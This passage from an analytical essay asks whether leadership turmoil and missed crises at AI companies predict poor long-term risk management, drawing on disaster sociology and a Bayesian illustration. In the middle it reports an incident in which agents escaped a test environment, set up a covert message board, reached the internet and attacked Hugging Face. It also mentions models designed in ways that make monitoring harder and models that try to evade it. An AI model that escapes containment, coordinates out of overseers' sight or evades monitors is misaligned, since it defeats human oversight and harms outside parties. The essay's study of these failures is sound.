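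Their letter also urges OpenAI to keep two promises that outsiders can check in future: to let independent safety monitors work inside the company, and to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models. The second promise was already in doubt before the dismissals. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI had released its Astra model after acknowledging that it was harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring. The senator's letter asked about design changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", which let a model do more of its reasoning where people cannot easily read it. OpenAI had chosen that design and released the model about a month before it dismissed the researchers.

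### Rules that held

OpenAI followed its Critical rule on hacking that same summer. It issued its August warning about Astra roughly four weeks after news of Heidecke's departure and a night after reaching its conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security standards, as its framework required. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but the process worked while safety systems had an interim head.

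OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Before the release, OpenAI had said it would limit access to the most advanced abilities, at first to a group of testers and then through a programme for defensive work. OpenAI itself judged whether those protections were adequate, so the release is weaker evidence than the pause that the rule held. The rule on hacking also did not stop OpenAI from making the model harder to monitor.

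About a month later OpenAI cancelled the launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI held its annual developer conference that week, when a new model would have had a large audience, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Robinson resigned the same week, and news of the three dismissals followed within days. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the disruption argument, because a safety test stopped a product at a commercially inconvenient moment, during a public dispute about safety.

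The rules that held were much more specific than the Superalignment pledge. A test result triggered them, the required response was clear, and the decision took days or weeks. The pledge had no schedule and no agreed measure, and it needed a favourable decision every quarter for four years. OpenAI was also under outside scrutiny in August and September, as members of Congress had demanded answers about rogue agents and Britain's regulator was monitoring the problem. Its conduct in those months is good evidence that a specific rule can survive turmoil while outsiders pay attention, but much weaker evidence about commitments that get little outside attention, such as long-term research.

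### Anthropic's breaks and changes

In 2020 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. According to the anonymous summary of the New Yorker's investigation, part of their dispute with OpenAI concerned its charter, which Dario Amodei had helped to draft. The charter promised that OpenAI would help a competitor that came closer to building safe AGI. In the 2019 investment deal with Microsoft, Dario Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers, which made the promise nearly worthless. If the summary is accurate, a contract with an investor weakened this commitment while the people who cared most about it were still at OpenAI.

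The split also shows why one company's loss may not be a loss to safety work as a whole. Anthropic's founders later published the first safety framework. Staff have since moved in both directions. Scandinaro, for example, left Anthropic for OpenAI. Such moves can still leave a gap at the company that loses people, which matters if that company has the more dangerous model.

Anthropic has also lost staff over safety. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) describes two cases. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models rather than safety, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors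 were moving.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, but that the risk from current models was low. State of AI notes that he said this while employed at Anthropic, weeks before the company had to describe its risks to investors. This is some evidence that Anthropic's staff could speak openly, though it is not directly comparable to OpenAI's dismissal of researchers, whom it accuses of mishandling information.

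Sharma resigned in the same month that Anthropic, citing competition, dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risks whatever its rivals did. The company still had its founding chief executive and was not in a leadership crisis. No public evidence links Sharma's resignation to the new policy. If they were linked, the policy might have caused the resignation rather than the other way around.

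On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government caused this disruption, so it was not an internal crisis. But a company's own safety framework is only one of the things that determine whether its models stay in use, and a plan that prepares only for resignations and boardroom fights would have missed this event.

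### Instability, competition or changed judgement?

The table sets out the main cases. The reasons are the companies' own.

| Event | People and authority | Promise or rule | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders leave; about 25 staff move to other teams | Team never gets near 20% of computing power | More emphasis on testing models in development |
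| Anthropic revises its policy, February 2026 | Same chief executive | Company drops its promise to cut its own models' risks whatever rivals do | Competition |
| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | Government overrides the company | Models return in under three weeks | Government order |
| OpenAI merges safety and research, July 2026 | Head of safety leaves; interim successor reports to a research executive | Framework stays in force | Faster training and releases |
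| OpenAI divides preparedness work, July 2026 | Subject leads report to the head of safety | Framework stays in force | OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, about 1 October 2026 | Safety leadership still in flux | Safety tests stop a launch | Model failed the tests |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, October 2026 | Company loses staff who worked with outside evaluators and other labs | Staff fear for outside monitoring | Breach of trust |

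Instability explains part of the Superalignment failure. Sutskever's loss of influence is a plausible mechanism, and several insiders say the team's chip shortage worsened around the same time. But the pledge was badly designed from the start, and the team was competing for chips with products that were earning money. The pledge was so vague that it might have failed even without the crisis, and a stronger commitment might have survived it.

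Competition is the better explanation for Anthropic's policy change. The company gave that reason itself, even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation, and Coxon's account from inside supports it. Competition also fits OpenAI's merger of safety and research, since Chen's memo starts from the faster pace of training and release. One can call the merger a change of judgement about how to organize safety, but the faster pace prompted it.

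A change of judgement is the hardest explanation to test, because a company can present almost any retreat as a better method. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework and no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler was still glad overall to see the update, and other experts praised its clearer risk categories. No leadership crisis was under way, although Candela gave up the preparedness post that month. To judge whether OpenAI had really changed its mind, outsiders would want to see research from before April 2025 suggesting that the tests were unnecessary, or a better test that replaced them.

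The explanations also overlap. A company preparing for a stock-market listing may push out executives, merge teams and speed up launches, all for commercial reasons. Departures and weaker safety work would then occur together even if neither caused the other. To support the disruption argument, one needs cases in which the crisis came first and commercial pressure stayed roughly the same. The November 2023 crisis comes closest, but one of Kahn's sources says the shortage started before it.

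### What a comparison with ordinary turnover would need

Lists of departures make OpenAI's safety leadership look exceptionally unstable, and Gizmodo likewise describes running safety there as a job that people keep leaving. However, the article says there is no direct evidence of a hostile motive behind Heidecke's exit, and suggests that the industry may simply still be working out where safety checks belong.

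Other senior posts at OpenAI have also turned over quickly. Twelve executives left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. The chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months in the job, while Heidecke had led safety systems for two years and worked at the company for five. In 2025 OpenAI lost its chief people officer, its head of communications and at least seven researchers who went to Meta. So the safety exits may be part of high turnover across the company. That would still be bad for long-term commitments, but it would not mean that OpenAI was driving out safety staff in particular.

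A proper comparison would start with the number of safety staff at the beginning of each year, because a list of people who left doesn't show how many stayed. It would compare their exit rate with that of other researchers at the same company with similar seniority and pay, and with rates at technology firms of similar age and growth. It would also count resignations, dismissals and transfers separately. OpenAI ended two of its safety teams mainly by transferring people, and a simple count of exits would miss those transfers.

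The choice of companies also matters, because news coverage concentrates on OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff resign in public and reporters can check the companies' conduct against published rules. Google DeepMind would be a useful contrast, since Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, still leads it. If its commitments have slipped about as often as OpenAI's, leadership turmoil probably matters less than it seems. xAI has changed owner, and Meta has rebuilt its AI staff partly with people from rival companies. Researchers could compare safety commitments at both companies before and after these changes.

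Two young companies founded by OpenAI's former leaders would be harder to include because they have had little time to make or break long commitments. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. Murati left in September 2024, on the same day as two senior researchers, and started Thinking Machines Lab. Its co-founders included Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems. One of the two researchers who left with Murati, Barret Zoph, was back at OpenAI by early 2026, according to Platformer.

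Researchers would also have to choose the commitments before they knew the outcomes. For each one, they could record who was responsible, how long the post was vacant after that person left, and whether the tests, staff numbers and computing power recovered within, say, a year. Companies already have most of this information but publish very little of it, and so far outsiders have learned about budgets mainly from people who resigned.

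## Why do organizations miss their own crises, and what does a miss prove?

An organization can have all the information it needs to foresee a crisis and still miss it. Sociologists have studied how this happens since the 1970s, mostly through explosions, crashes and oil spills, because official inquiries into such disasters leave unusually full records. Most of the evidence therefore comes from events quite unlike the dismissal of a chief executive. Boardroom crises rarely leave such records, and we know as much as we do about OpenAI's only because Musk sued.

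### How warnings go unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three major disasters in 1976 and published a book, *Man-Made Disasters*, two years later. He argued that such disasters were "failures of foresight" because the trouble behind each had built up for years. The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out his account of how they develop. At first, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. Eventually an incident exposes the gap in the defences, and the disaster follows immediately. Rescuers improvise, and an inquiry later helps people revise their beliefs.

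Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs. They may hold rigid beliefs about what can go wrong, concentrate on a small problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. In complex situations, they may have too much information to sort through. Safety rules may be so out of date that nobody notices when someone breaks them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it grows. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes how problems that nobody acts on then intensify until the organization fails.

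Organization itself causes some of this blindness. Turner suggested that people in an organization coordinate partly by agreeing to neglect the same things. He also thought that a hierarchy amplifies mistakes made near the top, because everyone below acts on them. If an AI company's executives choose the wrong dangers to test for, a diligent testing team will test carefully for the wrong dangers. Turner added that powerful groups define which hazards count, and executives are unlikely to include their own conduct.

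### Challenger

In her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how competent people can come to accept a danger they have seen and recorded. Barkett and colleagues recount that after earlier flights, engineers found erosion on the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and documented it openly. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and each return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong.

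The launch schedule had also slipped several times. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but the pressure to fly gradually changed this, and by January 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail, but they lost the argument. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

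Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and that their organization had kept giving them reasons to believe it. One cause of this belief was what she called structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and layers of reporting keep information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that some people in the teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk. Structural secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the engineers told NASA's administrators about the risk that night. Years of successful flights had given the administrators reason to discount the warning.

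The same thing could plausibly happen with conflict among a company's leaders. If a company survives several bitter disputes without splitting, its directors and staff may start to treat them as normal.

### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the Alaska pipeline, had a 248-page plan for spills in the sound, and the plan included a scenario for a spill almost that large. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studied why such a detailed plan was so little use.

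State regulators had insisted on the large scenario over Alyeska's objections, and Alyeska wrote in the plan that it thought such a spill "highly unlikely". The scenario assumed nearly ideal conditions, with calm seas, flawless communications and agencies that all knew their jobs. It assumed lighter wind than the plan's scenario for a spill one-fiftieth the size. All but 5% of the oil would evaporate, disperse or be recovered by the clean-up crews. In reality, the barge for the floating barriers was not loaded when the tanker struck, which caused a ten-hour delay. The responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had made it too dangerous to work near the ship.

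Clarke blames three barriers to foresight. One is what he calls the disqualification heuristic, by which experts filter out bad news and dwell on the good. The people in charge had gone twelve years without a catastrophic spill and so believed that one could not happen. A Coast Guard vice-admiral said "That's impossible" when told of the grounding.

Another barrier is over-organization. At least five official plans covered the spill and assigned duties to more than a dozen organizations, yet for days none of the large organizations protected the salmon hatcheries. Local fishers pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and saved one of the most important hatcheries themselves. Clarke argues that organizations work by routines that make them good at everyday tasks but slow in a rare emergency.

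The last barrier is spurious consensus, the mistaken belief that other people share your view of a risk. The oil industry and the state took the lack of public opposition as agreement to the environmental risks, which nobody had seriously debated in public. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake when they expected staff to accept Altman's removal. Their promise of a "seamless transition" also resembles Alyeska's assumption of calm seas.

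Clarke thinks organizations generally predict the future better than individuals or nations do, and says he studied a failure because failures teach more. A spectacular miss is compatible with a good overall record, so it doesn't by itself show that organizations are bad at foresight.

### Surprises that leaders could have predicted

The business-school professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins named a related kind of failure in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. A predictable surprise catches leaders off guard even though they had the information to anticipate it. They may not have recognized the threat, may have put other things ahead of it, or may have agreed that it mattered but failed to organize a response. Prevention usually requires sacrifices now for an uncertain benefit later, and leaders get little credit for a disaster that never happens.

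Kroll and colleagues make a similar argument about disasters including Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, so it is a misconception to call these disasters freak accidents. They see the same conditions in the technology industry, including permanent rush, cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news, and active concealment of risk.

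If most crises are like this, better forecasting won't prevent many of them. A board that already knows its chief executive and directors are in open conflict gains little from a more accurate estimate of the danger. It needs someone with the authority and motive to intervene. A company that saw a crisis coming and did nothing had better foresight than the evidence argument assumes, but it may be even less suited to managing long-term risk, since a safety framework is only useful if people act on what the tests find.

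### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all four operate in frontier AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. People who urge caution have to win the argument against people who want speed.
- **False assurance from prior success.** A company releases a model, nothing terrible happens, and the company treats that as evidence that both the model and its tests were sound.
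- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and different incentives, so a safety team's concern may never reach the person deciding on a release.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** The companies write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the regulator nominally oversaw.

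"Erosion" is an odd word for the last of these, since AI companies never had a strong regulator to lose. But the result may be much the same, because outsiders have few ways to catch what the company misses.

The paper's main recent example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the warning signs got lost. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents share information when they were supposed to work alone. The team also saw agents reach the internet, which should not have been possible. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software service hosting the board, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July.

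The leaders handling that incident did not know that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. Their staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board. They went on to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. At least five weeks passed between the first team's observation and the July outage without the information reaching the people who needed it.

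Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in their discussion of false assurance, but OpenAI's account fits structural secrecy better. Nobody seems to have hidden anything. One group had seen the behaviour, but the group with the authority to stop the tests treated the outage as a server problem. OpenAI also had monitoring tools that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. When the company later ran the newest version on the records, it found that the tool would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

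Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented". The event itself may have been, but the company had warned of the general danger in its 2025 framework.

The incident was an operational failure rather than an internal crisis, because nobody's job or authority had suddenly changed. It is still useful evidence about whether employees at OpenAI pass bad news up to their superiors. A board that wants early warning of a staff revolt depends on such reporting, as does a security team.

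In response, OpenAI has said it is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by checking what prompts each change to a company's safety rules. A company that is learning changes them when it gets new safety information, while one that is drifting changes them, usually by loosening them, when a competitor moves. By that standard, OpenAI's response to the incident looks like learning, while Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise because of competition looks more like drift. Two cases are far too few to judge an industry, and Barkett and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. They also grant that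 AI companies are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Nearly all of this research starts from a disaster and works backwards. The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his theory of normal accidents, complained that inquiries "examine only systems that failed" and ignore similar ones that did not. If investigators found ignored warnings before nine out of ten disasters, but nine out of ten organizations that never had a disaster were also ignoring warnings, then ignored warnings would not help predict which organization will fail.

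This weakens a piece of evidence that Barkett and colleagues use, a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. The finding makes it more likely that AI companies normalize deviance too. But the more universal the process is, the less we learn about any one company by finding it there.

Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in the light of what we learn later. After a disaster, investigators know which of many odd events mattered, but the people involved didn't know that at the time. OpenAI concedes that it is judging the early signals in its own incident "with the benefit of hindsight". We can't tell how serious the late-May lapse was without knowing how many other strange things its teams had noticed that month. Ignoring one of two would be careless, but ignoring one of hundreds, most of them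 harmless, would be easier to forgive, although the company would then have needed a better way to sort them.

Some warnings look clear only in hindsight. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that some accidents had no usable warnings. His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had good reasons to think this could not happen. Decades of experience and extensive laboratory work suggested that cracks in the metal grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Even if a panel burst, strips in the skin were supposed to confine the tear to a small area. But many tiny cracks along one line of rivets quickly joined into a crack too long for the strips to stop.

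Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. He expects more of them in highly innovative technologies, which would include frontier AI. His example is disputable, since the official investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance. But if he is right even some of the time, a perfectly competent AI company will still get some surprises, and they should not count against it.

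### What kind of crisis did the company miss?

We can't draw conclusions from a missed crisis until we know whether people in the company could have seen it coming. Some crises give no usable warning, as Downer says of the Aloha accident. The sudden death of a healthy founder would be an example within a company. A board can't foresee when that will happen, though a sensible one can still prepare for it.

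Other crises follow open warnings that people ignored or put aside. If a company's safety staff have complained for months about a lack of computing power and its researchers have started to resign, it should not be surprised when the head of the safety team leaves.

In still other cases, someone deliberately hides what is coming. The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman kept their plan from him because he could have tried to stop it. Bidders planning a hostile takeover, or researchers planning to start a rival company, would also keep their plans quiet. Failing to detect such a plan mostly shows that the planners kept it secret.

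The same crisis can belong in different categories for different people. Four directors planned Altman's removal and kept it secret from him and from Brockman, who chaired the board. No one secretly planned the staff revolt, and the four directors had several reasons to expect trouble, though not on the scale that followed.

### How much should a miss lower confidence?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. It says how far a new piece of evidence should change a probability, and the answer depends on how much more likely the evidence is if one explanation is true than if another is. Here the evidence is a missed crisis, M, and the question is whether the company is competent, C, or incompetent, I:

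P(C | M) = P(M | C) × P(C) / [P(M | C) × P(C) + P(M | I) × P(I)]

The left side is the probability that the company is competent given that it missed the crisis. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often competent and incompetent companies miss their own crises.

Suppose half of 200 companies are competent, and each company is about to have a crisis that someone has concealed. If 60% of the competent companies and 90% of the incompetent ones miss their crises, then 150 companies miss theirs, and 60 of those are competent. Learning that a company missed its crisis therefore lowers our confidence that it is competent from 50% to 40%.

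Now suppose the crisis was openly signalled, so that only 20% of competent companies miss it but 80% of incompetent ones do. The companies that miss it then include 20 competent ones and 80 incompetent ones, so confidence that a company that missed it is competent falls to 20%. If nobody could have seen the crisis coming, every company misses it and confidence stays at 50%.

| Kind of crisis | Competent companies that miss it | Incompetent companies that miss it | Chance of competence after a miss | Chance of competence after spotting it |
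|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | 100% | 100% | 50% | Does not arise |
| Concealed | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Openly signalled | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

With these numbers, the last column shows that detecting a concealed crisis raises confidence in a company much more than missing one lowers it. But outsiders mostly hear about the misses and seldom about crises that a company spotted early and defused, so a record built from news reports will make companies look worse than they are.

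Confidence after a miss also depends on confidence before it. Someone who was 80% confident in a company should fall to about 73% after it misses a concealed crisis, and to 50% after it misses an openly signalled one. If they started at 50%, two missed concealed crises would lower their confidence to about 31%, provided the misses were independent. Their confidence would fall less if the misses had a common cause, such as a chief executive who discourages bad news.

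The calculation also assumes that competent and incompetent companies are equally likely to have the crisis. That is probably false, because a well-run company should have fewer bitter disputes among its leaders. The crisis itself would then be evidence of incompetence, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

"Competent" here means good at spotting internal crises, whereas the evidence argument is about long-term risk. Suppose the two skills are only loosely related, so that 60% of the companies that are good at spotting internal crises also manage long-term risk well, compared with 40% of the others. Before any crisis, a company has a 50% chance of managing long-term risk well. That chance falls to 48% after it misses a concealed crisis and to 44% after it misses an openly signalled one. Unless the two skills are closely connected, even a miss that is strong evidence of a company's inability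 to spot internal crises is weak evidence about how well it manages long-term risk.

### Does foresight carry over from one subject to another?

The evidence on individual forecasters is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert predictions in the 1980s after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", who were consistently more accurate than others on a wide range of questions about world events. So there seems to be some general skill in forecasting, at least for well-defined questions that resolve within a year or so.

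That skill did not carry over well to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

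Some of the errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July.

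Forecasters have sometimes done much better than this. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in one survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and fairly close on several other tests. But they were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking ability, the area where OpenAI's models first reached the Critical level. Accuracy varied by subject even when the same people were forecasting the same technology in the same year.

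Todd's results count against a simple version of the evidence argument. The people running frontier AI companies have a poor reputation for managing their own organizations, yet as a group they predicted their technology better than most outsiders did. They see unreleased models and help decide what to build next, which is a reason to expect them to understand their technology much better than they understand their colleagues. Todd's comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it covers leaders as a group and doesn't show whether those who had missed internal crises made worse forecasts than the rest.

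A board's questions also differ in form from most forecasting questions. Before dismissing a chief executive, the directors need to know what the staff will do if they go ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls this a conditional forecast. AI systems now forecast at least as well as the best people, but he says researchers still need to learn how much of that success carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional ones. Safety decisions often depend on conditional forecasts too, such as what will happen if the company releases a model with a particular safeguard. If a board is bad at conditional forecasts about people, that may be better evidence about its safety decisions than its record of predicting benchmark scores, but nobody seems to have tested this.

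### Predicting capability is not predicting harm

A company can accurately forecast what its models will be able to do and still misjudge the damage they will cause. OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face incident to measure how good its models were at hacking, so it can hardly have been surprised that they could hack. It did not foresee that they would hack a real company during the test. To predict that, staff would have had to know how the agents would behave when they got stuck, which safeguards would fail, and whether the first people to notice would tell anyone who could act.

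The reverse also happens. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but correctly expected that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Forecasts of capability are also much easier to learn from. A new model comes out every few months, someone tests it, and the forecaster finds out how wrong the prediction was. Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback. Clarke points out that organizations build their routines from repeated experience, so they know least about the events they most need to prepare for. AI executives earned their good record by forecasting capabilities, where feedback is fastest. That record gives some reason to trust them when they say a dangerous capability is close, but much less reason to trust them when they say they have it under control.

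## Can an organization be reliable without foresight?

Failing to predict a danger matters less if people can notice it early and recover. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that resilience, which means recovering from dangers and learning from the experience, is usually a better strategy than anticipation, which means predicting and preventing them.

*Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes Wildavsky's description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". He connected the two strategies to two ways of handling new technology. Under trial and error, people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. Under what he called trial without error, nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it is safe. He objected that trial without error directs money and attention to predicted dangers, many of which never occur,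 and leaves people less able to cope with unpredicted ones. It can also block new technologies that would be safer than the old ones.

Wildavsky held to this view when it was unpopular. On 1 April 1979, four days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to a science magazine denying that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought accidents show that risk is a part of life.

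He did allow an exception for some large-scale harms. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. It would have to anticipate any difficulties it could not recover from. The worst AI risks seem to fit this exception. But anticipation works best when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, and nobody can do either very well for an AI system much smarter than people.

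### Organizations that cannot afford trial and error

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could easily have had disasters but rarely did. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. These became the standard examples of high-reliability organizations.

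Rochlin later listed what such organizations have in common. They must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating, but they must also perform well, so they cannot become safer simply by doing less. They avoid learning their main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". If their safety or service gets worse, people notice and complain almost immediately.

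The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the Berkeley group. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe, a professor of management, later condensed the findings into five principles. All five are visible on an aircraft carrier at sea, which *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes in detail.

Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors as signs of worse ones. The Navy's written flight rules, a "book of historical errors," forbid actions known to have ended badly. Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the obvious interpretation. On a carrier, young officers arrive with new ideas and long-serving petty officers defend the old ways, so even standard procedures get constant scrutiny. NASA managers did the opposite in 2003, when they treated damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a routine maintenance problem, and the shuttle broke up during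 reentry.

Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening now. Before each landing on an aircraft carrier, crew members set four engines that control the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the settings, ready to react to anything unexpected.

Commitment to resilience means keeping the ability to recover. On an aircraft carrier, most officers know several jobs besides their own. The carrier has only one Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the fighting, but each of the center's tasks has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on a nearby ship.

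Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. Even the most junior person on the flight deck must suspend flight operations without asking permission if they see a danger. Nobody punishes a mistaken call, and superiors often praise a correct one in public.

Weick and Sutcliffe say that the first three principles help people anticipate problems and the last two help contain them. But anticipation here means spotting a wrong setting seconds before a landing, not forecasting events years ahead. It takes much less foresight than the evidence argument requires, and a crew could be excellent at it without being able to predict a quarrel among admirals.

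### How carriers survive turnover

Aircraft carriers are the strongest counterexample to the idea that reliability requires a stable staff. Rochlin and colleagues report that half of a carrier's officers leave each year and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. The ship also has to rebuild its working routines from scratch roughly every eighteen months. Even an officer who is especially good at a task may never do it at sea again.

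Newcomers can't learn the work from manuals. The manuals describe individual tasks in detail, but nobody has written down how all the tasks fit together, and probably no single person in the Navy knows. Much of the knowledge stays with the chief petty officers, senior enlisted specialists who spend long careers in one field and move between similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers. Replacements arrive a few at a time, even mid-deployment, so experienced people are always aboard to teach them. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering his own job, training his juniors and learning about his next post at the same time.

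The researchers even credit turnover with making carriers safer. A stable crew can become complacent, but new arrivals make veterans explain and defend their routines. People who move between ships also take lessons with them, often as "sea stories".

By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times. Crews had set the arresting gear about a million times for these landings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, or roughly one in every million settings. The Navy kept no record of errors that someone corrected in time, so these figures show that crews catch their mistakes, but not how many they make.

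This performance depends on a lot of practice. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. They succeeded, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. They also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

The carrier study refutes a simple version of the disruption argument by showing that very high turnover need not make dangerous work less safe. But the Navy schedules and staggers its turnover, everybody knows who is in command, and the ranks, rules and training stay the same. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 was almost the reverse, since most of the staff stayed while the post of chief executive changed hands three times in five days. The carrier study doesn't show that flight operations would stay safe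 during a fight over who commands the ship.

The study also covers only part of what a carrier does. The Enterprise itself ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and the researchers suspected that a difficult exercise was partly to blame. Roberts concedes that the group studied subunits that may not represent the whole organization, and that most research in the field still starts by picking organizations that seem reliable. Research on disasters has the opposite bias. If many unreliable organizations also train constantly and keep backups, those practices may not be what makes carriers safe.

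### Perrow's objection

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, one part affects the next in an expected and visible order. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't see at the time. Loose coupling gives people time to stop and think, while under tight coupling one failure sets off another before anyone can intervene.

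| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
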